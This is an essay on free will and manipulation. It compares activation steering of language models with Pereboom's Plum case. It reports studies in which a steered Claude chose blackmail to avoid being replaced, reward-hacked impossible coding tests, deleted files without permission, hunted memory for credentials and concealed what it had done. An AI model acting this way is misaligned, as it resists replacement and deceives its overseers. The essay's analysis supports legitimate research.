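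This is weak evidence for a general trend, because the experiment used very few questions and the crudest kind of vector. Its author suspects that larger models store well-known facts in many places at once, which would make false answers unusually hard to produce by steering, whether or not models can also resist it more actively. One commenter tried a different method on Gemma 3 models with up to 12 billion parameters and saw no clear limit. Lu and colleagues' capping also worked on a model with 70 billion parameters without reducing its abilities. But it pushed the model towards the normal character it had after training, which may well be easier than making it give a false answer, such as that a falcon is an owl.

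## How closely does steering match what is done to Plum?

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes the closest real counterpart to the neuroscientists' button. Researchers strengthened the concept of desperation inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, which made the model more likely to blackmail someone.

### Desperation and blackmail

The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" to "brooding", and had the model write short stories about characters who felt each one. They ran the stories back through the model and extracted a vector for each emotion from its activations. To check that the vectors tracked more than emotional vocabulary, they used sets of prompts that differed only in a number. In one set, a user said they had taken a dose of the painkiller Tylenol and asked for advice. As the dose rose towards a lethal level, the "afraid"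 vector became more active just before the model replied, and the "calm" vector became less active.

In the blackmail scenario, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Without any steering, the "desperate" vector was most active as the model reasoned that only seven minutes remained and decided on blackmail. The vector's activation returned to normal when the model went back to routine emails. Across a set of such scenarios, an early version of the model used blackmail 22% of the time. Anthropic never released that version, and reports that the released one rarely does this.

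Adding the "desperate" vector raised the blackmail rate, and adding "calm" lowered it. *What Happens Inside Claude When It Decides to Blackmail Someone* (2026), an AI-generated podcast episode about the research, gives rates of 72% with "desperate" added, zero with "calm" added, and 66% with "calm" subtracted. It describes the added "desperate" vector as 5% of the typical size of the activations. These figures are second-hand, but the direction of the effects matches Anthropic's own account. Subtracting "calm" also produced the most extreme reasoning, such as "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL."

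The researchers found a similar pattern in programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly. One task asked for a function that would add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The test lists all shared a mathematical property, and the model used it to write a shortcut that passed the tests but would not work on lists in general. Getting a good score on a task without really doing it is called reward hacking. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failed attempt, peaked when cheating came up in the model's reasoning, and subsided once the shortcut passed. Steering with "desperate" made reward hacking more common, and steering with "calm" made it less common.

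Subtracting "calm" filled the written reasoning with outbursts ("WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT.") and, when the cheat worked, celebration. Adding "desperate" increased cheating by just as much, but in some cases the reasoning stayed composed and methodical, with no visible emotion. Plum's thinking would presumably look as ordinary from outside, since he is a selfish man reasoning selfishly.

### Comparing the two interventions

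| | Plum in Case 1 | Claude steered with "desperate" | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directness | A device alters his brain states | Engineers add a vector to its activations | Close |
| Timing | One push, just before he deliberates | A push that can continue while the model reasons and writes | Partial |
| Disposition or movement | His reasoning becomes more egoistic, and his movements follow from his decision | The model reasons and acts more as a desperate character would, and its words follow from later processing | Close, if "desperate" is the right label |
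| Secrecy from the agent | Nobody is said to tell him | Nothing in the prompt has to mention it | Close |
| What the manipulator knows | He will decide to kill White | Blackmail will become more frequent | Poor |
| Would it have happened anyway? | No | Sometimes, because the unsteered rate is 22% | Partial |

Neither intervention involves persuasion. The neuroscientists didn't argue with Plum, and the researchers didn't add an email to make Alex's position look worse. Steering strength measures how strongly a model is manipulated, as egoistic strength units do for Plum. The early Claude, like Plum, also already had the tendency that the intervention strengthened. It sometimes resorted to blackmail, with its "desperate" vector active, before anyone steered it.

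If the neuroscientists had instead made Plum's finger tighten on a trigger, they would have produced a movement without a decision. The equivalent for a language model would be to force it to output a blackmail email word by word. The "desperate" vector doesn't contain such an email, so the model still has to work out that it could use the affair to prevent its own replacement, and then write something suitable to the executive.

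The alteration is also temporary. When engineers stop adding a steering vector, the model's parameters are the same as before, and Plum's character presumably survives the button too. De Marco and Cyr describe a more drastic case of Alfred Mele's, in which psychologists erase the values of a kind woman called Sally while she sleeps and implant those of a killer. She wakes up surprised that she wants to kill her neighbour, but on reflection she finds that the desire fits her new values, and she acts on it. Retraining a model to be ruthless would be more like what happened to Sally.

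The timing fits less well if the engineers leave the vector on. It then affects every token of the reasoning and of the email that follows, which is more like the constant control that Pereboom abandoned in favour of a single push. But steering can also be brief and come before the answer, which is fairly close to pressing a button just before somebody deliberates. In another part of the emotion study, the researchers offered the model pairs of activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping to defraud elderly people, and steered it while it read one of the options. Vectors for pleasant emotions made it more likely to prefer that option. This can affect the later answer because a language model computes each new token using what it has computed for earlier ones.

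Case 1 does not say that Plum is unaware of the neuroscientists, though most readers will assume he is. A steered model is not told about the steering by default, since the vector never appears in the text it reads. An engineer could announce the steering in the prompt, and a model that understood the announcement might try to compensate, as Plum might if someone warned him about the button.

Hiding steering from a model's users differs from hiding the manipulation from Plum. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Anthropic planned to limit the help that its model Claude Fable 5 gave with developing frontier AI, using methods that included steering vectors, without telling the user. The company reversed this within 48 hours after a strongly negative reaction. The objection was that users would not know what they were getting, whereas Plum's ignorance matters because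 it leaves him unable to correct for the manipulation.

### What the manipulators know

Pereboom's neuroscientists know that their intervention will make Plum reach a particular decision, whereas the researchers who steered Claude could at most predict how often it would choose blackmail over many runs. The reported rate with the "desperate" vector was 72%, so more than a quarter of those runs ended without blackmail.

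Even the direction of the effect is often hard to predict. A moderate amount of "anger" made blackmail more common, but with a large amount the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Weakening "nervous" also increased blackmail. *Under Pressure* (2026), a pilot test on two much smaller models, added a vector for pressure and measured how likely each model was to choose a shortcut. The probability rose from 51.8% to 58.7% in the larger model and fell from 15.8% to 11.8% in the smaller one. The test used only four prompts, so the reversal may mean very little, though it fits the unevenness Braun found.

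The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's testing report for a later model, describes an experiment on real coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. Researchers cut the sessions off just before that point and let the model continue under steering. "Peaceful" and "relaxed" vectors made destructive acts more common, and "frustration" and "paranoia" vectors made them rarer. Writing out its reasoning before acting generally made the model notice the risks, and it did this less often under the "peaceful" vector. So a state close to the calm that had prevented blackmail in one model made another model more reckless.

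A vector that makes a model act without stopping to think is also a poor match for Plum, who still deliberates after the egoism button is pressed. It is more like a drug that makes somebody impulsive than like the button.

In another session from the system card, the model searched a running program's memory for login credentials it had not been given. Amplifying a feature for unsafe and risky code made this less likely, because the model more often called the task unsafe and refused to continue. Anthropic's explanation is that weak amplification can bring up the risky idea, while strong amplification also brings up its bad associations. If egoism worked like that in Plum, he might commit murder at 15 units but be repelled by the plan at 30.

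The engineers' ignorance comes partly from how people usually run these models, and they could remove much of it. A model's answers vary mainly because the software picks each token partly at random, but an engineer can set it to always pick the most probable one. The model will then give the same answer whenever the prompt and vector are the same, apart from occasional differences caused by rounding. The engineer could try increasing strengths until the model blackmailed the executive, then run the scenario again at the same strength.

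The engineer would then know the outcome about as well as Plum's neuroscientists do, and would also know that slightly weaker steering would have failed. The engineer can learn this by running the model beforehand, but the neuroscientists have to calculate their 15 units because they cannot run Plum through the same morning twice.

Manipulation doesn't have to guarantee the outcome, either. De Marco and Cyr discuss a variant of Sally called Paru, whose world is not deterministic. After the psychologists have changed her values, it is still open whether she will decide to kill her neighbour Peter, decide to kill his twin, or pass out. She kills Peter, and many people would still say that she isn't responsible. But Paru cannot decide to spare both twins, whereas the steered Claude sometimes didn't blackmail anyone.

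The runs in which a steered model refrained don't necessarily show that it resisted. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that variation from random sampling does not amount to choice or authorship. That seems right about the random draw alone. If the model gave a decisive token a 72% probability and the software picked another, the model did nothing more to hold itself back. But a published rate also averages over different scenarios, and in some of them the model may have had better reasons to refrain. We can't tell from the overall rate whether the model refrained by chance or because it was sensitive to the situation. What the rate implies for blame depends on whether steering can excuse an act at all when it only makes the act more likely.

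### Whether it would have happened anyway

Pereboom stipulates that Plum would not have killed White without the button. For a steered model, we can usually only put limits on how often steering made the difference. On the podcast's figures, 72 of every 100 runs with the "desperate" vector ended in blackmail, compared with 22 of every 100 without it. So at most 22 of the 72 would have ended in blackmail anyway, and at least 50, or about 69%, would not have. We can't tell which runs those are, so for any single blackmail email we can't be sure the vector made the difference. The rehearsed experiment would remove this doubt too, because the engineer could run the identical scenario without the vector.

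Some experiments start with a model that never makes the harmful choice. *The Pain Axis* (2026) describes experiments with a vector for pain and a choice between buttons, one of which only does harm. In 140 saved conversations where a user had insulted, dismissed or gaslighted the model, the unsteered model never chose the harmful button first in 560 opportunities. Under steering, models did choose harmful options over harmless ones. The smaller of two models, with 32 billion parameters, otherwise seemed unimpaired. It answered 138 of 200 factual questions correctly under the pain vector and 137 without it. The larger one, with 72 billion, fell from 100% to 76.5% on very simple two-option questions, so it was not in good working order, as Case 1 requires Plum to be.

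A zero rate without steering shows that the steering mattered, but not that pain did. Models steered with the pain vector were 58 percentage points more likely to press a button again if it was a sham than if it was real, which looks like a search for relief. When the researchers pushed the activations in a random direction instead, the difference was still 52 points. Most of the effect in that test therefore seems to have come from disturbing the model rather than from anything to do with pain. It is as though almost any disturbance to Plum's brain, whether or not it made him more selfish, would have led him to kill White.

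The blackmail results are harder to explain this way, because "desperate" and "calm" moved the rate in opposite directions. If any disturbance were enough to cause blackmail, adding "calm" should have caused it too.

### Is the vector a motive?

Many steering vectors have nothing to do with motives. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues made vectors that control the format and length of an answer and whether it includes a particular word. The wedding vector and the Golden Gate Bridge feature changed what the model talked about. None of these strengthens a motive for doing wrong. Pereboom's argument would not work if the neuroscientists' button changed only the format of Plum's thoughts or the topics he brought up.

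"Desperate" is a better candidate, at least if a motive doesn't have to involve feeling anything. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, the neuroscientist Nicole Rust compares emotion with memory. A laptop has memory in the sense that it stores and retrieves information, but nobody supposes that it experiences remembering. Anthropic uses "emotion" in a similar functional sense and says its results don't show whether the model feels anything. This functional sense is enough for a comparison with Case 1, because the relevant feature of Plum's egoism there is how he weighs his reasons.

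The cosmologist Hiranya Peiris doubts that the vectors represent even functional emotions. Peiris (2026) suggests in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that a model may mainly represent features of an agent's situation, such as how many options are left, whether anyone is watching, and whether the damage can be undone. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector made from stories about desperate characters would partly capture having few options left. Steering with that vector would then make the model continue as an agent with few options would, even if nothing in the model works like desperation.

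Peiris's main evidence from the steering experiments is that the model stayed composed while it cheated. Peiris argues that if desperation were driving the cheating, more desperation should have made the model visibly desperate. I don't find this decisive, since people can do desperate things calmly, and a model trained to be a composed assistant might well keep its usual tone.

The stronger evidence comes from unsteered behaviour. When Mythos Preview attempted a proof that could not be completed, its "desperate" vector was active while it was stuck. As it presented a wrong answer, "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors replaced the "desperate" one. Peiris thinks this fits a model tracking its situation, from being stuck to presenting finished work. It could also fit a model that wrongly believed it had succeeded.

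Anthropic found that the "desperate" vector also became active when the model read emails in which the executive begged a colleague to keep the affair quiet, so the vector doesn't stand only for the model's own state. This adds to the doubt about the match, because Plum's egoism is his own.

If Peiris is right, the steered model is more like a Plum whose neuroscientists make him feel cornered when he isn't. He might then kill White because he has misjudged his position, without being any more selfish than usual. That would still be manipulation, but through something more like a false belief than a strengthened motive.

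Peiris proposes checking the emotion vectors in episodes where Mythos Preview hid what it had done, for example by writing code that disabled itself after getting round a restriction. Anthropic examined these episodes with autoencoder features but reported no emotion measurements for them. If the emotion vectors were flat while the features for concealment were active, that would be evidence that what matters for this behaviour lies outside the emotion vectors.

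### A steered model as a stand-in for a person

A project at the MIT Media Lab reverses the comparison by using a steered language model to represent a person whose brain is being stimulated. *Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a hypothetical implant, an "AI-Symbiont", that reads and alters a person's neural activity. Nobody can ethically test such a device on people, and the technology hardly exists, so the researchers use a language model as the person and a second program as the implant. They justify this on the grounds that brains and neural networks both produce behaviour from distributed internal states that outsiders can decode and manipulate.

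According to *Simulating neural Integration*, the description published with the project's code, the stand-in for the person is Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. The researchers made a vector for deception and wrote 20 scenarios, half giving the model a deceptive role and half an honest one. The simulated implant measured whether the model's activations leaned towards deception or honesty. It then left them alone, pushed them further in the same direction, or pushed them the opposite way, with every push at the same strength. Claude rated each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7.

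Steering the model against the demands of the task harmed its performance more than steering with them improved it. The researchers conclude that the risks of badly aimed brain stimulation may be much larger than the benefits of well-aimed stimulation. The rating scale may explain part of the difference, though. A model that already plays an honest role honestly might score close to the end of the scale, leaving much more room to get worse than to improve.

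A simulation like this can help designers notice problems before anybody builds an implant. For example, a device that reads a person's state and amplifies it will amplify a bad tendency as readily as a good one. Rust makes a similar case for studying emotion in models, which avoids many of the practical and ethical obstacles to manipulating emotion in real brains.

The simulation cannot tell us how a stimulated person would behave. Stanford's Luo Lab warns in *How Emotions Affect LLMs* that computational systems may behave in ways that reveal little about biological brains. A brain might compensate for the push or have no single direction for deception, and a model with 3 billion parameters would not reveal whether either is true. The simulation also cannot support the analogy between Plum and a steered model, because it assumes a version of that analogy. To test the analogy, researchers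 would have to make comparable interventions in people and in models and compare the effects.

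## Is a steered output still the model's own act?

If somebody grabs your arm and swings it into a bystander, you don't need an excuse, because you didn't hit anyone. Some philosophers think Case 1 is similar because the neuroscientists leave Plum unable to act while the manipulation lasts, so he has done nothing to be blamed or excused for. If the same is true of steering, a blackmail email written under the "desperate" vector is not something the model did, and the question of whether to blame it doesn't arise.

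This objection uses "agent" in the narrow sense of something that performs intentional actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a very broad sense in which anything that brings about a change is an agent. A steering vector would be an agent in that broad sense.

### From constant control to a single button

In Pereboom's 2001 version of Case 1, neuroscientists have created Plum and control him much more closely than in the later version. They don't manipulate him all the time, but when they do, they directly produce "his every state from moment to moment". Pereboom also said that Plum typically regulates his behaviour by moral reasons when selfish reasons are weak.

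Several critics, including Fischer, Mele and Lynne Rudder Baker, doubted that this Plum was enough of an agent for the example to work. Baker objected that someone under continuous control would have no first-person perspective.

In reply, Pereboom accepted that the example must leave Plum an agent while making it plausible that he isn't responsible. He pointed out that brief outside influences often change how people reason without stopping them from acting. People tend to behave worse after disappointing news, and a bad smell can make them judge others more harshly. Like the smell, the single press of a button changes Plum's state for a short time, and he then decides what to do through his own deliberation.

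### Demetriou's dilemma

The most detailed criticism of the 2001 version came from Demetriou (2010), in *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*. Both Plum and the neuroscientists are supposed to control what Plum thinks, but the example doesn't explain how they share that control. Compatibilism survives whichever of them has it. If Plum does, the manipulation gives us no reason to excuse him, which is a hard-line reply. If the neuroscientists do, Plum is not responsible, but only because he can't regulate himself. This is a soft-line reply, because an ordinary person in a deterministic world can.

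Demetriou considers three ways Plum and the neuroscientists might share control. First, Plum's own states and the neuroscientists' signals might each be enough to produce his next state. He would then have killed White without them, and he seems responsible. Second, the neuroscientists might be links in the chain, passing signals from one of his brain states to the next, as the philosopher Michael McKenna had suggested. Then it matters whether they pass the signals on faithfully or alter them. Third, neither side's contribution may be enough alone. Then it again matters whether the neuroscientists make Plum do what he would have done anyway.

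Demetriou argues that the 2001 Plum has no working process of reasoning. In most people, each brain state helps to cause the next, but the neuroscientists cause each of Plum's states, and none of them causes the one after it. He is a bit like a character in an animated film, whose raised fist in one frame doesn't cause the punch in the next, because the animator drew both. Demetriou calls this suppressive manipulation. Plum's experiences might still be exactly like those of someone who was deliberating. She eventually concludes that suppressive manipulation destroys agency even if the neuroscientists happen to produce the same states Plum would have had without them, as long as they choose each one for their own reasons.

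Matheson's *In defence of the Four-Case Argument* (2015) answers that this would be a strange way to manipulate anyone. The neuroscientists give Plum an egoistic state because they want it to lead to further egoistic states, so they have no reason to stop it. They could monitor his brain and add something only when one state would not be enough to produce the next. Matheson calls them "causal enforcers" and compares them to a friend who keeps badgering you to do something you have already agreed to. You need the badgering to get you to do it, but it wouldn't be enough if you hadn't wanted to.

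A brain state never produces the next one entirely by itself. A hungry person decides to eat a cake partly because there is a cake in the fridge. Matheson grants that the neuroscientists' first intervention may interrupt Plum's train of thought, but the sound of a breaking window can also interrupt someone's thoughts, and that person is still an agent.

Matheson is a compatibilist, but he thinks Pereboom weakened a good argument by switching to the button. The newer Plum often reasons selfishly, and something as trivial as a motivational poster might have led him to commit murder. A compatibilist can regard this Plum as responsible but unlucky in his circumstances. Gentler manipulation makes it clearer that Plum acts, but less obvious that he is blameless.

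Existing steering methods differ in how closely they match the cases in this dispute. Adding a vector leaves the model's earlier states free to influence its later ones. Clamping is closer to Demetriou's picture, but it blocks that influence along only one direction. Capping is very close to Matheson's, because it adds only as much as an activation needs to reach a set minimum. To reproduce the 2001 Plum, an engineer would have to overwrite every activation that feeds into the answer, so the model would no longer be working out the answer.

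### Peacocke's neurophysiologist

Demetriou's argument concerned moment-by-moment control. Buckareff argues that a single press of the button also destroys Plum's agency, at least for this decision. His argument starts from a problem in the theory of action. On the standard theory, a movement is an intentional action if a suitable mental state, such as an intention, causes it "in the right way". That condition is meant to exclude cases like Donald Davidson's climber, who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope. The thought of letting go unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire to be rid of the weight caused him to lose his grip, but he did not drop the man on purpose.

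In 1979, Christopher Peacocke gave an example of a deviant causal chain that involves another person. A neurophysiologist reads from someone's brain that they intend to raise an arm, and decides to produce exactly the nerve impulses needed to raise it. The arm goes up. The person's intention matches the movement and helped cause it, but the neurophysiologist controlled whether the arm moved. John Bishop later called cases like this heteromesial causal deviance, meaning that the causal chain from an intention to the matching behaviour runs through a second agent's intentional action. Buckareff uses the term for cases in which the second agent takes over control that the first would otherwise have had.

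He thinks Case 1 has the same structure. Plum intends to decide whether to kill White. The neuroscientists know this and want him to decide on murder, so they strengthen his egoism to make sure he does. The causal chain from Plum's intention to his decision therefore runs through the neuroscientists' intention.

The two cases seem to differ, because Peacocke's neurophysiologist carries out what the person already intends, whereas Plum has not yet formed an intention to kill. Buckareff says that someone who intervenes can take over even if their intention doesn't match the person's. In his example, Maria intends to donate to Oxfam, and a neuroscientist called Mary takes over by intervening to ensure that Maria donates, even though Mary intends only that she give to some famine relief organisation.

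Buckareff then sets out two conditions that a process must meet to be an exercise of someone's intentional agency:

- The agent's own initiation: it begins with the agent forming an intention, from within and not by accident, in response to reasons.
- The agent's own guidance: the agent guides it until the intention is carried out, by continuing to respond to reasons and to the surroundings.

Plum meets the first condition, because his intention to make up his mind is his own. He fails the second, because the neuroscientists make him weigh his reasons so that he reaches the decision they want. Buckareff holds that their influence changes the kind of process taking place, much as an antidote turns a poisoning into a failed attempt at one. In Case 4, Plum meets both conditions, because nobody else is guiding him, even though the past determines what he decides. Buckareff can therefore distinguish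 the two cases in a way that doesn't depend on determinism.

Not everything that another person puts into an agent's brain takes away his agency. Buckareff describes a version of Plum with damage to the front of his brain, who can make decisions because a reliable prosthesis does what the missing tissue would have done. The device has no intentions and functions as a part of him. Neuroscientists who had pledged to help Plum achieve his goals, whatever they themselves wanted, would be like the device, and they would share responsibility with him for the murder. If neuroscientists were instead controlling Plum, replacing them with a machine would not by itself restore his agency, because a designer whose plan for Plum is carried out by the machine is controlling him by proxy.

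Even if all this is right, Pereboom could begin his argument with Case 2, where the neuroscientists program Plum and then leave him alone. Demetriou, writing as Mickelson (2017) in *The Routledge Companion to Free Will*, notes that Pereboom has proposed this as a fallback. Buckareff accepts that Pereboom could do this, but he suspects that most of the argument's appeal comes from Case 1, and he is unsure which reply to Case 2 is best.

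### Does the argument prove too much?

People deliberately influence one another's decisions all the time. Matheson mentions prisons that have painted their walls a shade of pink to make inmates less aggressive, and several studies suggest this works. An inmate who is wondering whether to start a fight might decide against it partly because of the walls. He has surely still made a decision, even though the causal chain from his intention to make up his mind to his decision runs through the governor's plan to calm him down.

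Buckareff could reply that the governor can't guarantee the result. When he explains why a second agent destroys the first agent's control, he stresses the second agent's power to ensure the outcome. But he also says that it wouldn't matter if the neuroscientists had only made Plum's decision more likely. He says this to show that determinism is irrelevant, and so gives up the easiest way to distinguish the neuroscientists from the paint. If he insisted on a guarantee, his argument would not cover a steered model that sometimes refrains, as Claude reportedly did under the "desperate" vector.

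Buckareff might instead appeal to the route the influence takes. Pereboom had compared the button to hearing that the home team has lost, and Buckareff answers that a fan who hears the result is responding to something in the world. That is true of news, which gives people something to think about, but much less true of a smell or a coat of paint, which can affect people without their noticing. If a friend keeps refilling your glass in the hope that you will finally tell your boss what you think of him, and you do, you still told him, even though the alcohol altered your brain quite directly. Matheson makes a similar point about Plum. If the trouble were that the manipulation takes place inside the brain, the neuroscientists could switch to a poison and a series of subsonic sounds.

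The neuroscientists in the button version also probably do not guide Plum in the ordinary sense. Guiding something usually means watching how it goes and correcting it. These neuroscientists press a button once and cannot raise the dose, even if news of a pay rise would lead Plum to spare White. They have predicted the outcome of his reasoning, but his reasoning still responds to his circumstances. Buckareff's description fits the neuroscientists in the 2001 version better than those in the button version, which he is writing about.

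Peacocke's own example raises a similar difficulty. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* compares it with Bishop's case of an assistant who holds together the wires connecting a patient's nerves. When the patient moves her arm, the causal chain runs through the assistant's intentional action, yet she clearly moves the arm herself. Peacocke dealt with such cases by ruling out every chain that passes through another person's intentions, which seems arbitrary.

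Bishop proposed that the difference lies in feedback. People normally sense how a movement is going and adjust it. When the assistant holds the patient's wires, the patient still receives this feedback, while in Peacocke's case it goes to the neurophysiologist, if it goes to anyone. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* objects that the neurophysiologist could relay the feedback to the patient, who would still not be the one moving her arm.

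A better explanation may be that the assistant lets through whatever signal arrives, whereas the neurophysiologist decides whether to act on it. If so, a second person destroys agency by replacing the agent's own responses, not merely by affecting them. The button doesn't replace Plum's responses, because he still weighs his situation. A steering vector of moderate strength doesn't seem to replace the model's either.

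### Three steered models

The objection has very different force for different kinds of steering, even if we suppose that the unsteered model is capable of acting.

This argument is strongest against an extreme clamp, like the one that produced Golden Gate Claude. That model mentioned the bridge regardless of what the user had written, but it still wrote a love story when asked for one. We might compare it to a lecturer with a vocal tic, who gives the lecture intentionally but doesn't intend the tic. When stronger steering makes the output incoherent, there is no intelligible act to attribute to the model, and this conclusion doesn't depend on a theory about second agents.

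The model steered with "desperate" is harder to classify. It still works out from the emails how to put pressure on the executive, so all the links that Demetriou found missing in the 2001 Plum are present here. Buckareff's verdict seems to depend on what the engineers intended. If an engineer wants a blackmail email and has found a steering strength that reliably produces one, the model carries out the engineer's plan, whereas a researcher who adds the same vector to find out what will happen has no such plan. But the two runs could be numerically identical, and it would be odd if the model acted in only one of them, however much the intention matters to how we judge the engineer.

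An engineer can sometimes get the same outputs by changing a bias in advance, which raises a further problem for Buckareff. That would be closer to Case 2, on which he takes no firm position. He could call the steering vector the engineer's proxy, like the machine that carries out its designer's plan, but then the edited bias and the program in Case 2 would seem to be proxies too.

Some vectors may also interfere with the first of Buckareff's conditions. The vectors that worked best for Ye and colleagues represent what a model is about to do. The researchers made these vectors cleaner and more stable by subtracting what the underlying states share because of the prompt and the text that follows. What remains may be closer to an intention to begin than to a reason to begin. If so, the engineer supplies something like an intention, which Plum's neuroscientists left Plum to form himself. The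 "desperate" vector, made from stories about desperate characters, more plausibly changes how the model weighs its options.

There is some direct evidence that a model can guide its own output while an engineer is steering it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used autoencoder features to push models off the subject they had been asked about. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes broke off with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question while the steering was still on. It did this at a rate of 3.8%, and smaller models did it less often. The researchers identified 26 features that seemed to be involved, and setting them to zero cut the rate of multiple attempts at an answer by 25%. In the runs where the model recovered, it seems to have been guiding the process while the engineers merely interfered. Its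 failure to recover in the other runs does not show that it had no control, since a person may also go along with an influence without noticing it.

Suppose engineers steer a third model towards its own stated aims. The model says it wants to stay honest when users put pressure on it, and the engineers add an honesty vector whenever its activations drift. This resembles Buckareff's prosthesis if the engineers are serving the model's aims. But if they would keep adding the vector even after those aims changed, their plan only happens to match the model's aims. The match wouldn't be surprising, because the same company may have trained the model to say that it values honesty.

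A steered output may not be the model's own act even if the engineers have a policy of going along with the model's aims. Bishop thought that Peacocke's neurophysiologist would still be in charge even if he made it a general rule to match the patient's intentions, since he would be the one deciding how the patient's body moved. Buckareff's helpers go further and pledge themselves to Plum's goals. Buckareff also gives weight to whether the agent is knowingly cooperating, which suggests that the engineers should at least tell the model about the arrangement.

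### Which thing would be the agent?

"The model" could mean the trained network, the character that users talk to, or the network together with whatever is steering it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue for separating the first two in *The Persona Selection Model*. A network that learns to predict text has to represent the people the text is about. For example, to continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, the network has to keep track of what David wants. Further training refines one character, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant. They think it is sensible to talk about the Assistant's beliefs and goals, as it is with David's, but more questionable to attribute them to the network.

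Anthropic describes two opposing views of what lies behind the Assistant character. On the "masked shoggoth" view, named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, the network has its own aims and plays the Assistant to further them. On the "operating system" view, the network only runs a simulation, and the Assistant is like a person inside it. Anthropic leaves open whether training produces any agency beyond that of the characters.

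| Candidate for the agent | Extreme bridge clamp | "Desperate" vector | Steering towards stated aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | The talk of bridges is not its act, though the rest may be | Probably its act, but Buckareff's argument could count against this | Its act, if the engineers really serve its aims |
| Assistant character | Not its act, if a different character has taken over | Its act, if it is still the same character | Its act, if the aims are the Assistant's |
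| Network together with the steering | Its act, if the output is coherent enough to be one | Its act | Its act |

If the agent is the network, steering comes from outside it, and all the arguments about Plum apply. But treating the network as the agent requires something like the masked shoggoth view. If the network only runs a simulation, it has no more agency than a theatre does, so steering can't take its agency away.

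If the agent is the character, steering could either change the Assistant's state of mind or replace the Assistant with a different character. Marks and colleagues point out that features for traits such as secrecy and sarcasm are strongly active on text in which people show those traits, and that injecting them makes the Assistant behave the same way. This fits both possibilities. An Assistant in an altered state would be in roughly Plum's position. If the network has switched to a different character, that character wrote the blackmail email, not the Assistant. Nobody has interfered with the new character, which was desperate from the start, just as a novelist does not manipulate David by making him more ambitious in the second draft.

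Golden Gate Claude called itself the bridge, which looks more like a change of character than an obsession. The model steered with "desperate" kept doing its job as Alex and sometimes kept its composure, so it is easier to see as the same character in a different state. These are impressions from the output, though, and there is no agreed way to count characters.

Finally, the vector might be part of the agent. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* suggests that even two people could be parts of one larger agential system. Buckareff denies this of Plum and the neuroscientists because they aren't an integrated whole and don't pursue agreed goals. That objection is weaker against a network and a vector, since the vector has no goals to conflict with the network's. But if we count the vector as part of the agent, we could just as well count the state that the button produces as part of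 Plum, and then nobody could ever manipulate anyone in this way. The combined system would also be an odd thing to blame, because it stops existing when the engineer turns the steering off.

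## Does steering work through the model's reasoning or around it?

Suppose the model steered with "desperate" did write the blackmail email itself. It might still have held back if the threat had been likely to get somebody killed, or if the executive had offered to keep it running. Its decision would then be reasons-responsive. Many compatibilists think people are responsible for what they do when they decide this way, through their own reasoning. But if the vector would have led to blackmail whatever was in the emails, the model's decision was not reasons-responsive, and compatibilists can easily give a soft-line reply.

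*Moral Agency in Silico* (2024) tests for reasons-responsiveness in unsteered models by giving them moral dilemmas, adding new information such as a personal relationship, and checking whether their judgments change. For a steered model, we need to know whether new information still changes its judgments while the steering is on.

### Steering and persuasion

An engineer who wanted the model to commit blackmail could also argue for it in the prompt. The model could then check the argument against the other emails and perhaps find a flaw. A steering vector contains no claim to check, so steering, unlike persuasion, seems to bypass the model's reasoning.

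Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) formalize this contrast in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. Prompts are finite strings of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so they can produce only a countable set of points in the continuous space of activations. Mishra and colleagues prove that a steered activation almost surely matches none of these points. Even a vector built to match a particular prompt at one token almost surely stops matching at the next. They compare steering to a brain-computer interface that moves a muscle by outside stimulation.

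The proof concerns only exact matches, so a steered activation could still be close enough to a natural one that later layers process the two in the same way. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) also derives a condition under which an added vector and a prompt have exactly the same effect on an attention layer, the part of the model that carries information between tokens. And Plum still deliberates, even though no conversation would have put his brain in exactly the state that the button produces.

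A more practical difference is that a prompt stays available while the model writes. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) asked models to reason as a Kantian or as a utilitarian. They then copied the activations at the last token of the prompt, at every layer, into a run without that instruction. The next-token probabilities matched those of the instructed run, but the answer that followed showed at most a tenth of the instruction's effect. The model apparently keeps using the instruction's tokens as it writes, and a copy of its activations at one token can't replace them.

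### Steering as a change of prior belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat prompting and steering as two ways of changing the same quantity. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Log-odds of zero mean an even chance. In Bayesian reasoning, one starts with prior log-odds and adds the weight of the evidence. Bigelow and colleagues propose that examples in a prompt act as evidence, while steering changes the prior:

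L = b + aα + γNᵏ

Here L is the log-odds that the model behaves like a target character, b is the value of L before any intervention, and α is the steering strength. N is the number of examples in the prompt that fit the character. The constants a and γ set how strongly steering and examples affect L, and k is less than 1, so each example adds less than the one before. The probability of the behaviour is 1/(1 + e⁻ᴸ).

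They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, with yes-or-no questions about statements that a psychopath, a narcissist or a nihilist might agree with. The prompts contained up to 128 earlier answers in character. After fitting the constants, they predicted the model's average answers at steering strengths they had left out of the fit. The correlation between the predicted and actual averages was 0.98.

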